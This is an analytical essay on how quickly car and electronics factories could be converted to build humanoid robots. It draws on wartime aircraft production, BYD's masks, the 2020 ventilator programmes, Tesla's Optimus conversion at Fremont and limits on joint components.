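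Final assembly needs a different kind of hall from a phone plant's, because an 80 kg robot can't be passed along a bench like a phone and needs a hoist, a stand and room to walk. A phone plant would also have to install equipment for calibrating finished robots, though this might not take up much space. If each robot took ten hours to calibrate in a 100-square-foot bay that ran for 7,000 hours a year, the bay could handle 700 robots a year, or seven per square foot. That is almost 80 times the annual output per square foot that Denain and Rivière assume for a whole factory.

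### What contract manufacturers have built so far

Contract manufacturers, which build products that other companies sell, have been moving into robots since about 2023. Lens has gone furthest, shipping more than 10,000 humanoids and robot dogs in 2025. It does not say how many of each it shipped, but a good part were probably dogs, because Omdia counted only about 13,000 humanoids worldwide that year, of which the Chinese company AgiBot shipped over 5,100, according to AGIBOT (2026). Lens built "thousands" of complete robots and modules combined for AgiBot, and had an order for 10,000 robot dogs from another customer.

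The company's robot subsidiary took in a little over 1 billion yuan in 2025. If all of that came from 10,000 finished machines, the average price was about 100,000 yuan, or $14,000. The true average may be lower, because the revenue may include parts.

Lens's output in 2025 was about 2 percent of its announced capacity of 500,000 robots a year. It aims to double its robot business in 2026, which would still leave the new plant mostly unused. Weak demand could explain this, since the announced capacity is about ten times the number of humanoids the world is likely to buy in 2026. For now, companies can add assembly capacity much faster than customers can find uses for the robots.

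LY iTech shows a similar gap. It signed its first agreement with AgiBot in 2023 and plans to build the capacity to assemble more than 100,000 robots a year. In 2025 it delivered over 5,000 "robots and components" to AgiBot, but that total could include very few complete robots. Its Chengdu base delivered 200 humanoids in 2026.

Other phone suppliers mainly sell parts. Gasgoo's *Seeking a "Second Curve," Listed Companies Collectively Bet on Humanoid Robots* reports that Everwin Precision delivered about 690,000 humanoid components in 2025 for around 100 million yuan, or roughly $20 each. At that price, most must have been simple pieces rather than joints. The article also lists the Apple suppliers Luxshare and Goertek among the companies entering the business. In the United States, the contractor Jabil agreed in February 2025 to build the Apollo humanoid for the robot maker Apptronik.

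Foxconn, the largest of them, has done less with humanoids than its announcements suggested. In October 2025 it said it would deploy them at its Houston plant, which makes AI servers for Nvidia (Reuters, *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant*, 2025). The following spring, a Foxconn engineer put the number at "fewer than 10" (Tuddenham and Sahota, *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*, 2026). These robots have wheels instead of legs, and they move parts and fasten screws on Foxconn's own line. At its technology show that autumn, Foxconn gave robots less attention than the year before and emphasised industrial and medical models (Liao, *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*, 2026).

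These companies show that the phone industry's skills transfer to making robots, at least in the thousands. They are weaker evidence that phone plants can be converted, because Lens built a new site for its robots instead of clearing out a phone plant. Lens had also worked on industrial robots since 2016. A contractor without a new site or that experience would take longer.

### BYD's face masks

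BYD's switch to face masks in 2020 is the best-known case of an electronics and car manufacturer changing products quickly. BYD makes cars and batteries, and its subsidiary BYD Electronic assembles phones for other brands. On 8 February, about two weeks after the lockdown of Wuhan, BYD announced that it would make masks and planned to begin volume production on 17 February. By 13 March it said it was making 5 million a day and called its mask plant the largest in the world.

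BYD could move this fast because it built its own production machines. According to BYD, 3,000 engineers worked on the project and finished the first mask machine in seven days, when suppliers usually needed 15 to 30. Each machine had about 1,300 parts, and BYD made 90 percent of them itself. The company had workers, clean factory space and machine shops to spare, but it did not make the masks on its phone and car lines.

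Masks, however, are easy to make. A mask has a few layers of fabric, a nose wire and two ear loops, which a single machine can fold, cut and weld together. It has no moving parts and needs no calibration. Five million masks weigh about as much as a dozen cars. To match BYD's achievement with robots, a contractor would have to build its own gear-grinding machines within weeks, then use them to make gears that last for years.

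Even mask manufacturers faced shortages and delays. The filter fabric became scarce across China, and its price rose more than tenfold. In April 2020, California ordered hundreds of millions of masks from BYD, most of them N95 respirators, which must meet a stricter filtration standard. American regulators rejected BYD's first application and did not certify the respirators until June, almost four months after the company began mass-producing simpler masks.

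## Earlier conversions: war production and ventilators

BYD made its masks without giving up its phone or car lines. The conversion in premise 2 is harder, because firms would have to stop making one complicated product and use the same factories to make another. Todd and others cite the American car industry as a precedent. It stopped building cars in early 1942 and spent the rest of the Second World War making army trucks, tanks, guns, aircraft engines and bombers.

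### Reuther's 500 planes a day

In May 1940, as German armies overran France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. American plants could make 15,000 at most. That December Walter Reuther, a leader of the United Automobile Workers union, proposed using car plants to make up the difference. In a radio talk preserved as *Speeches; Aircraft Production* (1940), Reuther said that the car industry used only half its capacity and could adapt the other half to planes. The Auckland Star (1940) reported that the idle half amounted to about 4 million cars a year. The plan's backers said that after six months of preparation it could produce 500 fighters a day, or about 150,000 a year.

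Socialist Project's *System Change, Class War, and the WW2 Economic Conversion Experience*, an essay sympathetic to the unions, describes how this would have worked. Car makers would delay new models for six months, freeing thousands of skilled mechanics and their machines. A board of government, company and union representatives would then treat the whole industry as one pool of equipment and give each job to the plant best suited to it.

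Even this plan implied a low conversion efficiency. A fighter of the time weighed nearly 3 tonnes empty, and a car about 1.4 tonnes. At those weights, the planes would have weighed 7 or 8 percent as much as the cars the same capacity could have made. Todd assumes 50 percent for robots.

Car makers thought the union's plan was impossible. They said that only 10 to 15 percent of their machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, could make munitions, while the machine-tool industry and the unions said 50 percent. In the transcript *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), General Motors' president, C. E. Wilson, objects that the plan never specified the plane's size or engine, and that few of the industry's heavy presses could make wings and fuselages. William Knudsen, a former General Motors president who ran the government's production office, later said of the plan, "We had to stall on that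 one."

The government dropped the plan within weeks. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, some of the reasons were good. The air force needed bombers more than fighters, and combat planes changed so fast that freezing a 1940 design for mass production might have been disastrous. Robot makers would face a similar problem if they tooled up whole car plants for a humanoid that was out of date a year later.

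### How much of the old equipment was used

The government banned car production after 31 January 1942, and the last cars came off the lines in early February. By June the industry had finished most of its conversion and was using about 66 percent of its machine tools for war work. The companies' estimate had been too low by a factor of at least four.

This is the best evidence for premise 2, but it is weaker than it looks. Some of the war work was close to what the plants already did. In 1941, military vehicles and their parts made up more than 56 percent of the industry's munitions, and they needed little conversion. The 66 percent is also the share of old machines that were put to some use, which can be high even if those machines meet only a small part of the new product's needs. When Ford prepared to build Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, its existing tools met about a tenth of the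 requirement, and the rest had to be new. A converted robot plant could likewise use most of its old equipment and still lack the gear grinders it needs.

Under the Army Air Forces, 61 percent of the money spent on aircraft plants went on machinery and equipment. So although Geschelin (1942), in *CONVERSION for WAR*, described car plants converting "with virtually no new machine tools", that can't have been true of aircraft work in general. Geschelin's figures suggest the reason is that aircraft engine parts took more machining. A connecting rod for the Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations, compared with 25 for a Cadillac's. If each operation took the same time, machines that had made 100 car rods would make 27 aircraft rods. The crankshafts were closer, at 80 operations for the Allison and 62 for the Cadillac.

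Car companies did best with products that resembled their own. They built well over half of the country's aircraft engines, but only Ford and General Motors assembled complete aircraft on a large scale. They also did much of the work in new buildings. Thorpe's list of wartime conversions in *The American Warfare State* marks several of the car companies' plants as new construction, including those of Buick and Dodge in Chicago.

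General Motors came closest to a true conversion of assembly plants. In 1942 it switched several car and parts plants on the East Coast to making Navy fighters and torpedo bombers, which the aircraft maker Grumman had designed and was already building. Grumman supplied sample planes held together with temporary screws so the car engineers could take them apart. The first fighter flew about seven months after car production stopped, and the plants eventually built more than 13,000 aircraft.

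Reaching full output usually took much longer than seven months. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives these averages:

| Project | Months to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Aircraft plant switching to another type of plane | 28 |
| New aircraft engine plant | 23 |
| Car engine plant converted to aircraft engines | about 23 |

Converting an existing plant saved almost no time for engines, because the special machinery took about as long to make as a new building took to construct. Aircraft plants that changed models lost less than 28 months of output, because they kept making the old plane while they prepared for the new one. A car plant could do the same by installing robot lines in one part of the building while still making cars in another.

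### Willow Run

The most famous wartime factory run by a car company was Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti in Michigan. In January 1941 Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego, which was building the four-engined B-24 bomber largely by hand. Consolidated hoped to make one a day. According to Sherman and Shackman's *Willow Run's Glory Days*, Sorensen stayed up that night and sketched a plant that would make one an hour.

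Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant on 18 April 1941 and began production that November. Majerczyk's *Overcoming Fear* dates the first finished bomber to May 1942, but the official history counts deliveries only from September, 17 months after groundbreaking. Ford's total for 1942 was 56 planes, most of which Consolidated and Douglas assembled at other plants. Willow Run made 31 planes in January 1943 and 190 in June.

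These results were so far behind schedule that people called the plant "Willit Run?". In September 1943 the air force's procurement staff proposed that the government take over management of the plant. Output then climbed quickly. Sherman and Shackman report a peak of 453 planes in March 1944, while the official history gives 428 in August. The counts may measure different things, such as planes finished and planes accepted. By either count, Ford took about three years from groundbreaking to reach the planned rate.

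The delay came partly from redesigning the plane for mass production. Consolidated's drawings were incomplete and inconsistent, so Ford redrew the whole aircraft. Its engineers used three large castings to replace a landing-gear pivot that had nearly a hundred welds. They also ordered more than 30,000 stamping dies, the number needed for eight or nine changes of car model. Other plane makers used dies of soft metal, which they thought was gentler on aluminium. Ford chose hard steel dies, which were more precise and lasted longer, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a page by The Henry Ford museum. But hard dies are expensive to change, and the air force kept changing the B-24's design.

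Staffing was just as difficult. Sorensen had expected to need 100,000 workers, but employment peaked at 42,331. Most recruits had never built an aircraft, so Ford ran a school to teach riveting and other skills. Detroit was 27 miles away, and Majerczyk explains that fuel and rubber rationing ruled out the daily drive. Workers lived in tents, trailers and shacks near the plant, and the poor housing led to high absenteeism. The first large public dormitories and houses did not open until early 1943.

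Ford eventually built 6,791 complete bombers and nearly 1,900 kits for other plants to assemble. The price of a B-24 fell from $238,000 in 1942 to $137,000 in 1944. By then the air force wanted a larger bomber, the B-29, which Willow Run never built.

Ford built Willow Run new for the bombers, so it provides little evidence about converting old plants. It is better evidence that car engineers could take over another industry's product and eventually make it faster than that industry did. In 1944 Willow Run produced more airframe weight, which excludes engines, than any other plant in the country.

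Willow Run's output also provides a rough check on the conversion efficiency. In 1944 the plant made about 42,000 tonnes of airframes in 2.5 million square feet, or 17 kg per square foot. A present-day car plant makes about 150 kg per square foot a year, which implies a conversion efficiency of 11 percent. If all the world's car plants matched Willow Run's output per square foot, they would make about 190 million 80 kg robots a year. Robots may not be as demanding to build as bombers, but this figure at least comes from a factory that ran at full rate.

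Willow Run's slow start was typical. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had delivered a plane. A year later, four new bomber plants in the Midwest and Texas were running at 20 percent of capacity or less. By 1944 the country had more munitions plants than it could use. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* attributes late deliveries mainly to poor management and shortages of materials and labour.

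### How fast output grew

Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after six demand shocks (sudden, large rises in demand). In the table, a multiplier of 2 means output doubled each year.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
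| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The increase was larger for synthetic rubber because production started from almost nothing, but the industry still took four years to build. The drone figure looks too low for Ukraine, where production went from small workshops to more than 2 million a year. The figure covers world output and may include many drones unrelated to the war.

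It isn't obvious how to apply these numbers to humanoids, whose output has recently been growing about fourfold a year, already faster than American fighter production grew during the war. Denain and Rivière assume that growth slows to one doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, or 2.5-fold a year, and that a shock then speeds it up. Their range of speed-up factors gives growth of 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year, and 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their separate estimate, based on factories and parts, is lower. The factors may be too high for a product that is already growing fast, since among the American wartime cases the boost was smallest for tanks, which had the fastest growth beforehand.

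Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, drew a much more optimistic conclusion from the same war in a comment on Todd's essay. Kokotajlo estimated that output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. From this, Kokotajlo suggested that a similar effort might increase humanoid robot output tenfold a year, from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years, even without superintelligence. Todd broadly agreed about how much could happen without superintelligence, but replied that tenfold growth for five years running "sounds like a lot" and that the war economy had not quite managed it.

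Kokotajlo's description of the war is about right if the tenfold rise took two years. A tenfold rise followed by two doublings is a 40-fold increase, and the weight of military airframes rose more than 4,000 percent between 1940 and 1944, or at least 41-fold. The forecast is weaker because it takes the fastest reading of the early surge and extends it for five years. Growth over the four war years averaged about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take about twelve years. The aircraft makers also had a head start, because British and French orders had been paying for new plants since 1939. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that this brought peak production forward by as much as a year.

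### Ventilators in 2020

Conversions go much faster when the product is already in production elsewhere. In 1953, after a fire destroyed its automatic transmission plant at Livonia, General Motors took over Willow Run, the former bomber factory, and was making transmissions there after twelve weeks of work. A transmission is full of precise gears, but the company already had the design, the trained workers and the suppliers.

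The American ventilator programmes of 2020 worked in a similar way. In March, as hospitals feared running out of ventilators, General Motors teamed up with Ventec Life Systems, a small company near Seattle that made at most a few hundred a month. General Motors prepared space in its electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and its purchasing staff found suppliers for nearly all of the machine's several hundred parts within days. The first ventilators from Kokomo reached hospitals in mid-April, about four weeks after the partnership began. The two companies completed their $489 million federal contract for 30,000 ventilators around the beginning of September.

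Ford worked with GE Healthcare, which had licensed a simple ventilator from Airon, a Florida company that made about three a day. The machine ran on the pressure of the hospital's gas supply and needed no electricity. Ford began making it in April at a components plant a few miles from Willow Run. GE's $336 million contract called for 50,000 by mid-July, and Ford finished them in late August.

| Programme | First output | Time from announcement to completion | Units |
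|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors and Ventec | about 4 weeks | about 5½ months | 30,000 |
| Ford and GE Healthcare | about 3 weeks | about 5 months | 50,000 |

Each programme made about as many machines in five months as the world's humanoid makers expect to ship in all of 2026, though General Motors made somewhat fewer. This suggests that a car company could put an existing robot into production at that scale within months, if it could get the parts. The precedent supports little beyond that, because both companies used working designs that had already passed medical review and started with suppliers who knew how to make the critical parts. Ventilators also lack the load-bearing joints that robots need.

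Both companies could make ventilators without giving up car production, because the pandemic had already shut their car plants and left workers, engineers and purchasing staff idle. The ventilator lines also took up only a small part of their factory space. Ford's ventilator was a simple one, and many doctors considered such basic models inadequate for the sickest Covid patients. A rushed robot programme might likewise produce large numbers of machines that could do only the easier jobs.

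### Command and profit

Wartime governments had powers that governments would probably lack in a robot boom. The War Production Board, set up in January 1942, could shut down civilian industries, order them to convert, and decide who received scarce materials. Before that, as *The Army Air Forces in World War II* explains, no car company would convert its plants unless its rivals did too, because it would lose its place in a booming car market. The government built new plants for the car companies instead. A ban on car production then solved this problem by stopping every company at once. It also freed materials from an industry that had used 18 percent of the country's steel and half its rubber.

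Profit still mattered. Socialist Project quotes Secretary of War Henry Stimson as saying that "you have to let business make money out of the process". In June 1940 Congress cut the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 percent of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. By August the War Department had contracts for only 33 of the 4,000 planes that Congress had funded seven weeks earlier. Manufacturers agreed to sign after Congress replaced the limit with a tax on excess profits and let them write off new plants over five years. The government eventually provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

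For robots, the prospect of profit might partly replace the pressure to convert that the ban created in 1942. Aircraft were more trouble for car makers to build than cars and brought lower returns, whereas Todd suggests that early profit margins on robots could be 90 to 99 percent. The first company to convert would then gain an advantage over its rivals. Todd still thinks that incentives and coordination were probably stronger during the war.

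Profit is less likely to produce the coordination seen in wartime. During the war, rival car makers visited one another's plants, exchanged staff and shared previously secret processes. Aircraft engine makers cut the scrap rate for a cylinder head from about 50 percent to less than 6 by sharing one company's foundry methods. A robot maker that found a better way to grind gears would have a strong incentive to keep it secret, and its rivals would have to solve the same problem themselves.

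The government also covered the losses when projects failed. It spent more than $23 million on a cargo plane factory in New Orleans that delivered two aircraft before the war ended. Private investors would have to accept similar losses on robot plants, along with the risk that a rival's better design would make their tooling worthless. Many would take that risk if the expected profits were large enough. But they would probably wait for a working robot before converting a profitable car plant, whereas the government ordered aircraft factories years before it knew how many planes it would need.

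### Detroit then and now

A contract with a car company in 1942 also covered more of the supply chain than it would today. Ford's River Rouge complex made its own steel, glass and castings. General Motors owned companies that made bearings, spark plugs and electrical equipment. Both have since sold many of their parts businesses. Converting their plants today would therefore provide less of the machinery needed to build robots, and their suppliers would have to convert or expand as well.

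Even in the 1940s, the aircraft programme depended on a few specialists. Two companies, Cleveland Pneumatic Tool and Bendix, made almost all the shock-absorbing struts for American landing gear and held the patents. They preferred enlarging their own plants to licensing competitors, and officials often had to press such specialist firms to let new suppliers in. Ford and several other companies, including a division of General Motors, eventually began making struts too. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, compared with the three struts a B-24 needed.

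## How long it takes to retool a car plant today

Premise 3 is that converting a factory to robot production takes between a few months and a few years. In the Second World War, car companies needed about 23 months to bring a converted engine plant to full production. Present-day estimates are often much shorter, partly because many include only retooling, in which a company removes the old production equipment, then installs and tests the new. These estimates leave out the preparation before the old line stops and the ramp from the first finished units to the planned rate of output.

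### The steps of a conversion

A car company goes through roughly the steps below when it gives a plant a new product. The durations are typical, but individual projects can fall well outside them.

| Step | Typical duration | Needs the factory floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the design | 6–12 months from a working prototype | No |
| Ordering and building equipment | 6–18 months | No |
| Stripping out the old line | 1–3 months | Yes |
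| Installing and starting up the new line | 3–6 months | Yes |
| Trial builds | 2–4 months | Yes |
| Qualifying parts and processes | 3–6 months | Partly |
| Ramp | 6–18 months | Yes |

Freezing the design means engineers stop changing the parts, so toolmakers can cut moulds and fixtures to fit them. Changing a part after that often means remaking a tool.

A standard robotic arm may arrive within a few months of the order, but a complete automated line often takes more than a year because it is custom-built. The supplier designs the line around a product whose design is already fixed, builds and runs it in the supplier's own factory, then takes it apart and ships it.

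Once the line is in place, workers build trial batches to find parts that don't fit and stations that can't keep up. The company also has to qualify its parts and processes, which means proving that they consistently give good results. Each supplier makes a batch on its final tools at full speed, and the buyer measures and tests it. Durability takes longest to prove. Testing a joint that should last 10,000 hours for its full life would take nearly 14 months of running day and night. Engineers shorten such tests by using heavier loads or higher speeds, but they risk missing some slow kinds of wear.

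Done one after another, these steps would take from a little over two years to more than five, but companies overlap many of them. They design the product and order the equipment while the old line is still producing, and they qualify parts during the trial builds. Only stripping, installation and trial builds require other production on the floor to stop, and together they take about 6 to 13 months. Volkswagen lost less production at its Zwickau plant in Germany by converting one line at a time. It began making the electric ID.3 there in November 2019 and kept making petrol Golfs until June 2020.

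### Retooling compared with building new

Denain and Rivière estimate that fully retooling an American car assembly plant can take 6 to 10 months. Building a greenfield plant, a new plant on an undeveloped site, usually takes more than two years in the West and 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 months in China if cost is not a constraint.

Denain and Rivière's example of an American retool is Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which they describe as having converted from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. That was Ford's plan, and the conversion was unfinished when they published their study in April 2026, about four months after production stopped. Ford announced the project in August 2025, stopped building the petrol Escape there in December, and planned to launch an electric pickup in 2027. Even on that schedule, the launch would come at least a year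 after the last Escape and almost a year and a half after the announcement.

Some American conversions have taken much longer. General Motors stopped making cars at its Detroit-Hamtramck plant in February 2020 and started making the electric Hummer there 21 months later, in November 2021, although the pandemic probably explains part of the delay. At its Orion plant, also near Detroit, the company stopped building the Chevrolet Bolt in December 2023 to prepare for electric pickups. It postponed the pickups because demand weakened, and in 2025 it decided to make petrol trucks and SUVs there instead, starting in 2027. The plant will have gone at least three years without making a vehicle, mostly because General Motors changed its plans for what to build. Robot makers could easily change their plans too while designs and markets are still unsettled.

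Retooling in 6 to 10 months therefore looks achievable when the design is final and the equipment is ready to install, but that is faster than typical. These were also conversions from one car to another. A robot maker would not need a new body shop or paint shop, which are among the slowest parts of a car plant to rebuild, but it would be installing kinds of equipment that few people have run at high volume.

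Retooling a car plant instead of building a new one saves a Western company more than a year, but saves a Chinese company little or no time. Chinese builders can put up a factory while equipment makers are still producing the machines, so already having a building doesn't help production start sooner. An old car plant also has to be stripped before the new machines can be installed. Tesla's Shanghai plant, which Denain and Rivière use as a reference point, went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, partly because Tesla already made the same car in California and knew what equipment and parts it needed. China's idle car plants could still save a robot maker money, and they have trained workers nearby.

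These ranges also describe one plant at a time. Denain and Rivière calculate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff. At 300 million robots a year, that becomes 1.2 million construction workers and 1.2 to 3.6 million staff, which is still a small share of the world's workforce. Equipment is more likely to cause delays. If hundreds of plants ordered robot production lines in the same year, they would all depend on the few companies that build automated lines, and the last plants to be supplied could wait much longer than 10 months.

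### Fremont: from luxury cars to Optimus

Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, is the clearest case so far of a company turning a car line over to humanoids. Tesla began preparing well before the line made its last cars. In October 2025 it was already planning a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Finxter's *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons?!* notes that Tesla said in its update that month that it was installing its first Optimus production lines. These may have been small lines for early batches.

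In late January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X in the second quarter to free their space at Fremont for robots. At the time, Tesla expected the first Optimus line to start "before the end of 2026", according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026). In April it moved the date up to late July or August, with a ramp that S&P Global (2026) calls gradual.

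Musk explained on the April call why even this would be hard. "You can't dismantle some gigantic production line overnight," he said, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Just Told Investors to Be (Really) Patient With Optimus* (2026). According to Dolphin Research's summary of the call, crews would follow the last cars down the line, dismantling the equipment for battery cells, packs and motors first and final assembly last. Tesla would then need months more to install the robot lines, wiring, communications and test rigs. Musk thought no company had ever gone from the last car to a new product in four months.

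The last cars left the line in early May. Tesla then cleared the old lines in 46 days, according to Auto24's *Tesla демонтувала конвеєрні лінії Model S та X для виробництва роботів Optimus*, which cites a video that Tesla released in July. Crews used heavy machinery to remove conveyors, many robotic arms and the concrete pits in the floor.

Reports differ on how long the new equipment took to install. On 2 July, 财联社 wrote that Tesla had removed the old line and installed the new one in about four months. But the last car had left only two months earlier, so this can't be right if the work began after that. The report may have presented Musk's four-month target as the actual time, or the four months may include earlier work in parts of the building that the car lines no longer occupied. The line was still incomplete in October, when Musk said that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of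 it (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

### Did production start in August or October?

Both dates are defensible because they refer to different events. Tesla was making robots at Fremont before either date. It built a few dozen a week in small test batches in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. These figures come from The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, as summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). On the July call, Musk still said Tesla would "soon start production".

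Tesla announced the start in its quarterly report of 21 October. The report listed the line's status as "Early Ramp", according to 易. Output therefore reached the hundreds a week in August, and Tesla first reported robots that met its standard for mass production in October. The first such robot may have come off the line some weeks before the report.

| Event | Since the January announcement | Since the last car |
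|---|---|---|
| Several hundred robots a week (August 2026) | 6–7 months | 3–4 months |
| Tesla reports the start of production (October 2026) | 9 months | 5½ months |
| Large-scale production, on Musk's schedule (fourth quarter of 2027) | 20–23 months | 17–20 months |

August's output is the latest figure. If "several hundred" means 300 to 500 a week, Tesla was building 15,000 to 25,000 robots a year, or about 2 percent of the line's designed capacity. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026. That would be about 52,000 a year, roughly half the number of cars the old line could make. Tesla has not confirmed any of this. Hale (2026) points out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk again gave no number of robots in December.

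Few of the robots do factory work. According to Lambert, Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and data collection, and those in its plants carry out specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla plans to sell a different version, which has to meet stricter durability standards. 易 reports that Tesla wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and generate training data. At August's rate, building that many would take between five months and a little over a year.

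### What Tesla kept and what it bought

Tesla reused the building, its power supply and loading docks, and presumably most of the permits for running a factory on the site. It also kept many of the people. Lambert says Tesla moved workers and engineers from the Model S and X to the robot programme, along with dozens from the Model Y. The rest of the factory went on making cars. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists capacity for more than 550,000 Model 3s and Model Ys a year at Fremont, over five times the capacity of the line Tesla was about to remove.

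Almost all the production equipment at Fremont appears to be new. Besides the dozens of smaller lines for components, Cailian Press (财联社) describes a production line bought in Germany. During the war, by contrast, the car industry found some military use for about two-thirds of its machine tools. The Fremont conversion was closer to putting a new factory inside an old building, and it mainly saved Tesla the time and cost of construction.

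Tesla's second robot plant gives a rough idea of how much time the company saved by reusing its old building at Fremont. The April 2026 update shows site preparation for an Optimus factory next to Tesla's car plant in Texas. According to MarketBeat, Musk expected production there to start around the summer of 2027, about 15 months later. At Fremont, five and a half months passed between the last car and Tesla's announcement of production, so using the old building seems to have saved nine or ten months. That is a smaller saving than Denain and Rivière's figures for the West suggest, but the Texas plant is next to an existing factory and has yet to open.

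The conversion was quick partly because Tesla did not wait for the design to be final. Finxter reports that Musk intended to keep changing the hardware after production began. By October, 易 writes, most of the robot's mechanical and electrical design had settled, but not the hands, which need custom gears and have to survive long use. The Information found that the hands and some of the automated equipment were holding up production, and Lambert adds that parts were arriving at the line misaligned. Starting before the design is final gets a company to its first robot sooner, but the company then loses some of that time rebuilding tools and rejecting parts as it increases production. The Texas plant is meant for the next model, Optimus 4, so Tesla may be preparing a new design before it has built the current one at full rate.

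### Planned and achieved output at robot plants

Companies that built their robot plants from scratch are also far below their planned output.

| Plant | Planned robots a year | Recent output, as a yearly rate | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility, RoboFab | 10,000 | 150–500 | 1.5–5% |
| Figure, BotQ | 12,000 | about 150 in 2025 | about 1% |
| Lens Technology | 500,000 | just over 10,000 in 2025 | about 2% |
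| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million | 15,000–25,000 in August 2026 | 1.5–2.5% |

Agility, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, announced RoboFab in Oregon in September 2023. It expected to make hundreds of robots in the first year, and more than two years later it was still making hundreds. Figure, a Californian start-up, presented its BotQ factory in March 2025, so its first-year output is weak evidence of what the plant can do. Omdia's estimate of 150 robots counts shipments, which may leave out robots that Figure kept for itself. Lens's figure includes robot dogs.

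The shares are similar, probably for different reasons. Agility and Lens are short of orders and might be able to make many more robots if customers wanted them. Tesla can use thousands of robots itself, so the slow start at Fremont is better evidence of how hard humanoids are to manufacture.

Tesla also missed its earlier targets. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that the company aimed to make several thousand Optimus robots that year, and techyes reports that Musk predicted 5,000. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped about 150 in 2025. The output in August 2026 is therefore a large improvement, but about a year behind the original plan.

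Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, has allowed more time, two to three years, for a smaller plant. In January 2026 it announced an American factory that would be able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, which is 3 percent of Fremont's designed capacity.

### From the first robot to the full rate

At Fremont, the ramp to full production will probably take several times as long as the retooling did, since Musk does not expect the full rate before late 2027. On the July call, transcribed by AllMind, he said that Optimus would be harder to scale than any other product Tesla had made, because the difficulty depends on how many parts are new. He expected the ramp to be "quite flat and long" at first. In April he had called the 2026 production rate "literally impossible to predict", according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026).

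Even on Musk's schedule, output has to grow 50-fold, from about 400 robots a week in August 2026 to 20,000 a week in late October 2027, doubling about every 11 weeks for 14 months. Tesla's output grew faster than that between the spring and August, but only from a few dozen robots a week, when adding a shift or fixing one bad station could double it. For the later doublings, every supplier has to double its output too.

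The shape of the ramp also affects how many robots the line has made by the end of it. If output grew at that steady pace, the line would make about 300,000 robots over the 14 months, compared with about 1.2 million if it ran at full rate from the start. Assuming full capacity from the day a converted plant opens therefore overestimates its output in that period by a factor of about four, even if the ramp goes to plan.

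Tesla's last big ramp at Fremont took almost a year instead of the planned six months. Tesla began building the Model 3 there in July 2017 and aimed to make 5,000 a week by the end of the year, but didn't reach that rate until the end of June 2018. Musk later blamed too much automation, and Tesla had to add an assembly line in a large tent outside. The Model 3 was an ordinary car in most ways, with an established supply chain for parts such as wheels and windscreens. If the Optimus ramp also takes twice as long as Musk hopes, Fremont will reach its full rate around the end of 2028, more than two and a half years after it built the last Model S. Willow Run, which started as an empty field, took about three years.

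Premise 3 therefore holds, but "a few months" applies only to the first robots. A Western company with its equipment already on order could probably start producing robots on a converted line three to six months after the last car. Reaching full output would take one and a half to three years from the last car, if suppliers could deliver enough parts. A Chinese company could expect a similar ramp-up whether it converted an old plant or built a new one.

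## Components that would run short

Those ramp times depend on suppliers delivering enough parts, which is premise 4. This is a safe assumption for most of a humanoid's parts, because other industries already buy them by the million or billion. The exceptions are the precision parts in the joints. The world makes enough of the scarcest ones for about half a million robots a year, while the argument requires enough for hundreds of millions.

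### How many robots today's parts could supply

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots each component would allow by dividing the number the world makes in a year by the number in one robot, assuming every unit goes to robots. For example, the world makes about 3 million precision planetary gearboxes a year and their reference robot has six, so the ceiling is 500,000 humanoids a year. The last column below shows how far output of each component would have to rise to supply 100 million robots a year.

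| Component | Ceiling, humanoids a year | Rise needed for 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 200-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 200-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 100-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 80-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 80-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 67-fold |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 40-fold |
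| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 27-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 22-fold |

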